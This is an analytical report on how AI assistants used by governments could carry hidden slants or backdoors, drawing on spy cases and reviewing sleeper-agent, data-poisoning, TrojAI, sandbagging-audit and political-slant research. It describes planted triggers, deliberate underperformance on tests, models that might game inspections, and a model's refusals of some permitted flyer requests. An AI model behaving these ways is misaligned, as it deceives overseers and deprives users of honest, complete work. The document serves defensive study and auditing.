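SolarWinds told American regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the affected software. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On those figures, they exploited around 0.6 per cent of the organisations they could have entered. The added code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the intruders, who then chose which victims to pursue. This restraint helped them stay hidden for months. The security company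 FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network.

An attacker who controlled a hosted assistant could be just as selective. The company's servers could give altered answers to one ministry and ordinary ones to everyone else, and researchers testing the product from their own accounts would find nothing wrong. This is harder with downloaded weights because everyone receives the same file. The attacker would have to build the targeting into the model, for instance as a backdoor triggered by the ministry's name, and anyone with a copy could search for it.

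The intruders used Orion to spy. Their operation shows that a state can reach thousands of organisations through one supplier and that a valid digital signature offers limited protection. Nobody has shown that the operation changed what officials at any of the nine agencies believed.

An attacker can sometimes compromise software by becoming one of its trusted developers. xz Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to the volunteer who maintained it. Other accounts, possibly part of the same effort, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker into computers through their remote login service. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

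A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Jia Tan had earned the project's trust with more than two years of good work, so a review of most of that work would have found nothing wrong. Freund was lucky that the backdoor caused a delay he could measure, which a slanted answer from an AI assistant need not do.

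### Kim Philby and Ana Montes

Spies inside governments have also earned trust through good work. Kim Philby, a senior officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spied for the Soviet Union for decades. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) recounts how he rose to head the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later became MI6's chief liaison officer in Washington. He could see whom his colleagues suspected and which sources they valued, and he helped Britain and the United States interpret Soviet behaviour.

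The public record on Ana Montes is fuller. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) follows her career in detail, though it is heavily redacted. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she worked at the US Department of Justice and was angry about American policy in Nicaragua. In September 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She became its analyst for Cuba in 1993 and kept the post until her arrest in September 2001.

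Some of her Pentagon colleagues called her "Ms. Cuba". She briefed congressional leaders and their staff, and advised the military's Joint Staff after Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to an exile group in 1996. She also helped write the national directives on what American intelligence should try to learn about Cuba from human sources. This gave her some influence over what evidence was collected, as well as how others interpreted it. The head of American intelligence gave her one of his highest awards, partly for encouraging analysts of Cuba to work together.

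In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which advises senior policymakers on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies, accepted Montes for a research fellowship. She was already under suspicion, so the DIA froze outside assignments for all its employees to keep her out without alerting her.

She passed a polygraph test, took no classified papers out of the building and memorised what she wanted to tell the Cubans. She also avoided searches that her job could not explain. One counterintelligence official told the Inspector General that his side had caught her only by luck.

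### Did Montes change American views of Cuba?

The best-documented harm Montes did was to American spying. According to The Condor Years, damage assessments found that she exposed at least four American agents in Cuba. The Miami Herald reports that she also passed on details of military exercises and plans. It is much less certain whether she changed what American officials believed about Cuba.

Michelle Van Cleave, who headed American counterintelligence when the official damage assessment was finished, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2012 that Montes had been able to influence estimates about Cuba in conversations with colleagues. Few people were in a better position to know, but her spoken statement gave no example, and she was addressing a subcommittee that had met to discuss Cuba as a threat. Her claim is also hard to check because conversations leave little record.

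Investigators looked for slant in her written work. An unnamed senior DIA official told The Washington Times (2003) that they were going through every product she had helped to write, which meant hundreds of reports from 15 years. Officials had long described the agency's analysis as biased towards portraying Havana as harmless. The terms of reference for the damage assessment, however, concentrated on which secrets she had put at risk. Most details of the damage were still classified when she left prison in 2023.

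Montes denied having slanted her reports. A convicted spy's denial is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Inspector General's finding that she tried hard not to say or write anything the available intelligence could not support. Her access to secrets depended on her reputation, and she could have lost both by making a strange judgement about Cuba.

Her caution does not rule out slant, though. An analyst can mislead readers with well-supported statements by choosing which ones to include, and a reviewer who checked her report line by line would find no mistakes.

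The few published examples of Montes possibly skewing her analysis are open to dispute. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who pursued her, wrote a book about the case, but Peters finds only conjecture on this question in his review of it for the Lexington Institute, *"True Believer" Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. Peters reports two examples from Brian Latell, formerly the CIA's top analyst for Latin America. Latell says Montes accepted Cuba's claim that the senior officers it convicted in 1989 were drug traffickers, whereas he believed that Fidel Castro's government was purging rivals. He also says that in 1993 she argued, against the available evidence, that Cuba's military wanted closer relations with the United States. She may have been helping Havana in both cases, but honest analysts also misread secretive governments, and these are only two examples from a 16-year career.

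Much of the argument concerns an unclassified 1998 Pentagon report that called Cuba's military capability "residual" and the threat from it "negligible". Accounts differ on how much of it was Montes's work. Peters writes that she worked on it. The Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group opposed to the Cuban government, says she drafted a Pentagon report in 1997, probably the same one, and notes that Castro praised it as objective. Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* criticizes a member of Congress for later quoting a "discredited" report by Montes in a letter urging President Obama to take Cuba off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. If so, her work was still in use more than seven years after her arrest.

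Peters compares American assessments of Cuba before and after Montes's arrest. Several years after it, the Pentagon had not revised the 1998 report, although a harsher one would have suited the Bush administration. In 2005 the intelligence agencies even became less confident that Cuba had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. The mild view of Cuba may have been right, which is plausible because the country had lost much of its Soviet support after 1991. Alternatively, Montes's colleagues may have adopted her view and kept it after she left. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it counts against the idea that American assessments were mild only because Montes was there to influence them.

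On 23 February 1996, Montes arranged for American officials to question a group of retired American officers who had just toured Cuba with a Washington think tank. Cuba shot down the exiles' aircraft the next day. A representative of the think tank then told the press that the US government shared the blame. One of Montes's colleagues suspected that Cuban intelligence had staged all this to sway American public opinion, and that she was involved.

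A DIA investigator interviewed her and others who knew about the meeting. The others confirmed her account, and he could not substantiate the allegation. His findings do not clear her, because he also failed to discover that she was a spy. But readers who know she was one will tend to interpret any coincidence as part of a plot.

### The Israeli misjudgement of 1973

Intelligence services can also be badly misled without an enemy inside. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after Israeli intelligence had received reports of their preparations. Graves explains that Israeli analysts were relying on an assumption that became known as the "conceptzia". They expected Egypt to hold off until its air force had the upper hand, and Syria to stay out of any war that Egypt did not join. Because the warnings did not fit this assumption, the analysts underestimated their importance. The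 Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, later treated the assumption as central to the failure.

Ignored warnings look clearer in hindsight, when everyone knows which ones mattered. The case is still a reason for caution about suspicions of Montes, because honest analysts misjudged a neighbour's army on the eve of a war. A mistaken report on Cuba likewise does not show that its author was working for Havana.

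The case also suggests that officials would be least likely to resist influence that confirmed what they already believed. They would soon get annoyed with a slanted assistant that contradicted them and start checking its sources, but one that agreed with their assumptions would seem reliable. If the transport ministry already regards a manufacturer as safe, an assistant could leave that view unchallenged by ranking a security warning ninth out of ten. Removing the assistant later would not correct the view.

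### Whether an assistant is in Philby's position

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at the Citadel, an American military college, uses these cases to argue that agencies should treat AI models as a problem for counterintelligence, the work of protecting a service against spies and other disloyal insiders. An assistant that prepares a morning brief selects the reports, orders them and describes their uncertainty before the analyst starts work. Like Philby, the assistant is close to where officials turn information into judgements, and it can do harm there without stealing anything.

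Graves's concern bears on the CIA's plans. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" built into its analytic platforms would help draft key judgements. Graves counts a faulty model as a counterintelligence problem only if it has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. She classes an invented fact as an accuracy problem and a software flaw as a cybersecurity problem. Pistillo and colleagues also start their definition of an insider from authorised access, and they list Montes as an example.

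Much of the comparison also holds for a civilian ministry. Suppose the official writing the note on railway signalling gives her AI assistant 40 documents and asks for the five most important points. The assistant has to leave out nearly everything, and she does not have time to read all 40 herself. It has no secret sources and does not know whom the ministry suspects, but within that task it has more control over what she sees than most of her colleagues do.

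Graves's own example from 1973 blurs her categories. The Israeli analysts betrayed nobody, and their basic failure was inaccuracy. A model that consistently ranks the wrong evidence highest may likewise be mistaken rather than disloyal, insofar as loyalty applies to a model. An agency often cannot tell at first whether it needs a counterintelligence officer or a software engineer, so it should probably not divide the work between them too strictly.

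The more serious weakness is that the historical cases offer little public evidence that spies changed official judgements. Graves shows that Philby was in a position to distort official judgement, but she does not name a judgement that he distorted. Montes held a similar position for years, and investigators searched her reports for slant, yet the public evidence that she changed American assessments consists of one official's general statement and a few disputed examples. Perhaps better evidence is still secret, perhaps slant is too hard to prove, or perhaps both spies mostly left analysis alone because stealing secrets was more useful to the governments they spied for. The analogy gives much better support for the claim that an assistant could shape what officials believe than for any claim about how often this would happen.

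In some ways an assistant could mislead officials more easily than Montes could. Analysts at other agencies also worked on Cuba, and some of them thought less of her than her Pentagon colleagues did. They could read the same evidence and object. Suppose five analysts each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing that an important report is missing from a draft. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five start from the same assistant's summary, which omits the report, they may well all miss it. A government that gives every department the same assistant therefore loses some of the disagreement that can help expose a human spy.

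In other ways, Montes was much better placed than a model with a crude slant to avoid detection. She learned in her first year at the DIA to stop criticising American policy in front of colleagues. She also decided what to pass on and could stay silent whenever a subject became dangerous. A model with a crude slant towards one manufacturer will keep favouring it even at sensitive times or after a journalist has started asking questions. Only a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty might behave more like Montes, and such a model is still hypothetical.

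A ministry can question a model far more often than a suspected spy and, as Graves points out, can also pause and copy it. It can give an assistant the same tender document a thousand times with one manufacturer's name and a thousand times with a competitor's. Nobody could have tested Montes this way by asking her to write the same assessment twice, once about Cuba and once about an identical country with another name. A ministry can also take an assistant out of service at once, without a pretext such as an invented freeze on staff transfers.

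These advantages depend on somebody running the tests, and on the model behaving in them as it does in actual use. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA both spied for Moscow while working for agencies responsible for catching spies. Graves concludes from their cases that a trusted insider who understands the checks can influence what they find. A model that recognised a test might also be able to influence its result.

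Keeping a copy of the model would help most after a compromise is discovered. Graves notes that a company can repair its model but cannot withdraw the judgements officials have already based on it, so someone must work out which to reopen. In the Montes case, investigators had to reread hundreds of reports and guess what a loyal analyst would have written. A ministry that had kept the questions, the documents and a copy of the model could put the old questions to a different model and look for decisions where the change made a difference. If it had used a hosted assistant and the company had since replaced the model, the ministry would have to reread old notes, much as the DIA did.

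## Laboratory experiments on hidden behaviour in AI models

A ministry can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, but this helps only if hidden behaviour shows up in the answers. Researchers have tested how often it does by training a model to misbehave in a chosen way, giving it to inspectors who do not know what that behaviour is, and counting how many find it. Unlike the people who reread Ana Montes's reports, these inspectors can find out afterwards whether they were right.

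### What researchers have managed to plant

The best-known early experiment is the 2024 "sleeper agent" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, as the Foundation for American Innovation recounts. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models, and that one kind of training meant to remove it sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, which hid the problem from testers. Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider may only be able to publish text.

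Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, examined how much text such an outsider would need. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights by which developers measure a model's size), and put 100, 250 or 500 tainted documents into the training data. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would protect large models. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

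Souly and colleagues planted a very simple behaviour in which the model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They chose it because it was easy to measure, but an official would also notice it easily. In a smaller experiment, the model switched from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. A slant towards one railway manufacturer would have to persist in fluent prose across many different questions, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They did not test whether the gibberish would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

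So a small amount of text can change a model, at least crudely. The American government spent several years on the separate question of whether the model's owner would find out.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019. The programme used the word "trojan" for a backdoor that somebody has deliberately put into a model. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report, dated January 2026. The programme assumed that somebody else had trained the model, and that the buyer had the weights but could not see how it was trained. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model is in roughly the same position.

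The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, ran the tests. It and its partners produced 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with trojans. Research teams wrote detection software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. The machines it used were cut off from the internet. No person inspected these models, so the scores measure only the performance of automatic tools.

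The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without prompting it. It is fast and worked well on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, but it did much worse on larger ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

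In one round with large language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated the trojaned models from the clean ones. The trojans in that round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar change had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. But the finding matters for a ministry, because a slant that appears in only half of the relevant briefs could still be useful to a foreign state.

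False alarms were a problem throughout. Models that nobody had tampered with sometimes learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that detectors mistook for planted trojans. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker may be able to exploit them too. Removing a trojan was also harder than the programme's researchers had hoped. Their methods reduced the unwanted behaviour, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was free of trojans.

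Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1 per cent, belonged to the rounds for large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Most of the others handled images or narrower language tasks. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible inputs is so great and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They ran and carried out the programme and want more research, so this pessimistic conclusion suits their interests, but it is consistent with their results.

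The TrojAI researchers recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering while the model is running, and monitoring continuously for odd behaviour, since no single safeguard is enough. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one, which directly supports using more than one safeguard. The other recommendations are sensible, but TrojAI tested detectors and did not compare organisations that follow the advice with organisations that don't.

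### Inspectors with and without the weights

People and AI systems can also inspect models for hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Four teams searched for the objective, and three found it. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed.

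The team that failed could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data. Outside auditors are often in this position, and a ministry that rents a hosted assistant would be too. One failure is weak evidence, though, because another team might have asked better questions. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped the successful teams. This matters a lot for governments, because a ministry that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights but not the training data. Switzerland's Apertus is a rare exception.

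A larger experiment gives some reason to think that access to a model's weights alone helps less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inspected them. It could chat with the model under inspection and use extra tools, and it then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the inspector succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a further model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the model's internal workings did worse than that, and on some models they did worse than chat alone. Searching the training data, which none of the tools allowed, may have made the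 difference in the exercise by Marks and colleagues.

The inspector succeeded in about half of its runs on the easiest group of models and in 22 per cent on the hardest. Both groups contained the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. A ministry that checks its testers against an easy example could therefore become much too confident in them.

Two of the planted behaviours resemble what a ministry might worry about. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI when the conversation turned to particular laws. On one version of this model, the inspector found the slant in one of 16 runs by chatting and in 15 of 16 with better tools for generating prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The inspector rarely found this by chatting, but one of the prompting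 tools exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Testers could thus find behaviour aimed at one group of users if they had the right tool and thought to pose as members of that group.

Inspectors can also wrongly flag harmless models. The British government's AI Security Institute gave a team five models, two of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the inspectors judged only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming. When they were allowed to train the models further, they judged two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. The tests had clear correct answers, unlike a note on whom to exclude from a tender.

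*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that question-and-answer audits have missed small-scale secret loyalties that researchers planted in AI models for study.

### How many questions are enough?

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000 and testers choose their prompts at random. The chance that all of *n* prompts miss it is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, the testers need 0.999ⁿ to fall to 0.05:

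n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 prompts, which the invented ministry, with its 4,000 assisted drafts a year, would get through in nine months. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in 100,000, the number rises to about 300,000. Sending 300,000 prompts is easy to automate, but a person or a program has to judge the answers.

Testers may trigger a hidden behaviour without recognising it. Anyone would spot gibberish, but few would notice that a competent note on signalling equipment leaves out a security flaw. If a reader recognises only one slanted answer in ten, the testers' chance of detecting the behaviour with each prompt falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and they need almost 30,000 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this happen with a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The inspector had summaries describing the growing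 enthusiasm, but it mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

Testers can narrow down which prompts to try. If they suspect a particular manufacturer and its name is the trigger, swapping names in the same tender document will reveal the behaviour almost at once. A ministry that suspects no one in particular can start with the questions its own officials ask, because a trigger that never comes up in the ministry's work cannot affect its decisions. Testers must still suspect the right thing, but two recent methods try to find hidden behaviour without any prior suspicion.

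### Searching without a suspect

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that detects backdoors in open-weight models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to leak fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor, and the scanner searches these fragments for likely triggers. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

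Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a test on 13 models would still produce no false alarms about half the time. If one model in a hundred were also compromised, the scanner would flag nearly six in every hundred, and only about one in seven of those would have a backdoor. A ministry would have good reason to look more closely at a flagged model, but it would be unwise to accuse a foreign supplier because of the flag alone.

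The scanner needs the model's files, so a ministry that only rents access to a model cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and slanted advice would vary. Microsoft says the scanner is no "silver bullet" and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to imitate the internal workings of a suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two diverged. One of the behaviours they planted resembles a slanted government assistant more closely than anything else in these experiments. The model favoured redistribution of wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

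The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious and scored the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The slant aimed at officials scored about 0.32, well above the 0.02 expected by chance. The other three backdoors the team had built scored between 0.44 and 0.74, so this one was the hardest to find. The researchers had also included a few groups because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That is plausible, but a ministry could not check the assumption for a trigger it did not know. Someone would also still have to read the suspicious prompts and work out what they had in common.

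### From the laboratory to a ministry's assistant

Most of these models were small. Souly's largest had 13 billion parameters and Microsoft's had 14 billion. The main AuditBench models had 70 billion, but the leading commercial models are probably larger, and their developers rarely publish the size. Detection may get harder as models grow, as weight analysis did in TrojAI. Better AI inspectors may make it easier, since the one in AuditBench often failed to use useful evidence it already had.

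The researchers also chose and planted every behaviour themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops more diffusely. The slant that gave Taiwan the wrong National Day, for example, had no trigger to reconstruct, and there was no clean copy of the model to compare it with. The inspectors in AuditBench and in the exercise by Marks and colleagues also knew that there was something to find. An official testing a new assistant does not know whether there is, and after 3,000 ordinary answers she has to decide whether to keep looking.

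None of these experiments took place inside a government system or tested whether ministry staff would notice an altered model running with the ministry's own system prompt and document store. Those conditions could suppress a planted behaviour or trigger it many times a day. The chance that a real ministry would catch a slanted assistant is therefore unknown, and the laboratory success rates are not a substitute for it.

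## Tests of political slant in released models

The models that governments download or rent come with no record of planted behaviour, so inspectors cannot check their findings against one. People who test these models for political slant have to decide what counts as a slanted answer, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

### American tests of Chinese models

The best-known test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the evaluation concerned ability, cost and security, but one part counted how often the answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. That part used 190 questions in English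 and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. CAISI had also chosen questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position, and few questions that come up in a transport ministry are of that kind.

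CAISI's most recent evaluation to include such a test, from December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and added tests in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in the other two languages. These figures are not comparable with the DeepSeek ones because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

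CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek's models, belongs to the US government, a rival of China, and American companies sell competing models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". For Austrian or Swiss officials, that argument would also apply to American models. CAISI has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists American dominance of international standards among its aims. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. It called the DeepSeek results preliminary and endorsed no system, MeriTalk reported.

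These points don't make the figures wrong. The bigger problem for other governments is that CAISI's test did not count the US government's narratives, so a model that repeated all of them would have passed perfectly.

The centre's duties include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, but it seems to have stopped publishing this kind of result. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered only ability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers ability, security and safeguards. The official American figures therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced. There may also be unpublished tests. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) cites a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were scoring Chinese models with a standard set of questions.

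Private testers have reported much higher rates. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder reports that the models answered wrongly or dodged the question 60 per cent of the time in English and 67 per cent in Mandarin. NewsGuard counted evasions as failures, whereas CAISI's measure of agreement with talking points might not. Ten claims are also too few to conclude much from the seven-point gap between languages.

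Testers disagree about whether the language of a prompt affects the answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of the chatbots DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a company's own chat service can filter answers in ways that a downloaded copy does not. A ministry would have to test the copy it runs, in the language its officials use.

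### When the question is about another country

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, examines what Chinese models write about other countries. CEIAS asked four models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. The topics ranged from food to political opposition. Another model, Claude, scored each answer from 0 (it stuck to the country in question) to 3 (it barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric).

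Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Beijing's messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. For example, a question about Australia's view of the international order produced praise for the Communist Party's leadership and for China's friendship with Australia. The subject triggered these messages, and whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. On the ten most affected topics, the average share of answers scoring 2 or 3 was 24 per cent in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin.

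An official would notice if her note on press freedom in Estonia turned into a Chinese foreign ministry statement. A slant this crude makes an assistant useless on some subjects, but it isn't a promising way to influence anyone secretly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 could be a bigger concern because users have less reason to distrust it. It stayed on the subject much more often, failing about 14 per cent of the time in both languages. On questions about Taiwan, however, it failed 97.5 per cent of the time. When asked about Taiwanese food, for example, it began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

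CEIAS asked each question once per language through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various companies hosting the models. Those companies may add their own instructions, so a copy of a model on a ministry's server might behave differently. Claude scored the models, but its developer competes with the companies that made them, and no human panel checked all the scores without knowing which model wrote each answer.

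The tests that report both languages give these results:

| Test | Models | What it counted | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 (TechRepublic) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreement with misleading talking points | 5% | 12% |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with talking points | 7% | 26% |
| NewsGuard (The Decoder) | Five Chinese models | Wrong or evasive answers to false claims | 60% | 67% |
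| CEIAS, April 2026 | Four Chinese models | Answers diverted to China, ten topics | 24% | 59% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would form a very different view of Chinese models from one who saw only the third. The rates mean little without the questions used to produce them, so a ministry that wants a useful figure should write its own questions.

### American and European models

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024, later expanded), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several parts of the world to describe thousands of political figures, then examined how favourably each description presented the person. This meant they did not have to choose a list of controversial claims. The later version used all six official languages of the United Nations.

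Models from different regions rated the same people differently, and a single model's ratings changed with the language used. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at the international or domestic market. Buyl and colleagues conclude that the views a model expresses appear to reflect those of its creators. Because the method has no neutral baseline, it can show that a French model and a Chinese model rate a politician differently, but not which of them is slanted.

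For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked 25 current models hundreds of open questions about China in several languages. He ran the test for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. DeepSeek R1 was at the pro-China end of his ranking and the American Grok 4.7 was at the other end. Between them, models from different countries were mixed together. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leaned further towards China than MiMo V2.6 Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and France's Mistral Large 4 leaned further than most of the American models. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing plainly. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence.

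Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively by Western liberal standards, or sides with government authority. The third criterion would include views that many people in Singapore or Hungary hold for their own reasons. But the definition is at least public, and he applied it to every model.

He also found that some models gave answers more favourable to China when the system prompt placed them at a company in mainland China rather than in the United States. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results too, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which response the questioner expected. A test in one format may therefore be a poor guide to how the model drafts a memo. Some models also inserted Beijing's terminology about Taiwan into routine tasks that were only loosely political, where few officials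 would think to look for it.

The language effect extends to American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune on peer-reviewed research in Nature that found Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit*, a website by the same researchers, describes a newer version of their method. A model answers the same question in both languages, Google Translate puts the answers into one language, and a panel of six models judges which is more favourable to the country. The panel includes DeepSeek V3.2 as well as American models, and the order of the two answers is random.

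A model's slant can benefit a state other than its supplier. StopFake summarises an audit by the group Policy Genome in which DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Its answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. A ministry in a country with many Russian speakers could thus get Moscow's view from a Chinese model. The content of Russian websites may explain the slant.

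American developers have also added slants, apparently out of caution. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, a newsletter article, describes tests by the oversight board that reviews Meta's decisions. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The refusals may be meant to protect users in countries where such a flyer can lead to prison, but they also protect authoritarian rulers from criticism, which Anthropic presumably did not want.

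A model's country of origin also predicts little about the advice it gives in a crisis. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek more than 400 crisis scenarios and compared its choices with those of other models. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but its choices resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. A foreign ministry that banned Chinese models for being too aggressive could get similar advice from an American one.

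Most of these tests are about China. Austria's GovGPT runs on a Mistral model, and the tests show how Mistral's models discuss Xinjiang, but not whether they favour French trains or French positions on farm subsidies. Nor would the tests help the Swiss administration find out whether Llama favours American arms suppliers.

### National models built on foreign weights

A government can adopt a foreign model without the model's name appearing anywhere. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen was the base for 39 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the American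 economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

Some of these derivatives are presented as national models. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has used several foreign bases. In November 2025 its developers released one version built on Qwen3 and another on Google's Gemma. Singapore's developers had complained that American models had an American bias, but a Chinese base replaces an American outlook with a Chinese one. A university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025 as an Emirati achievement, though it was built on Qwen2.5. The university released a second version in January 2026, built on its own base model.

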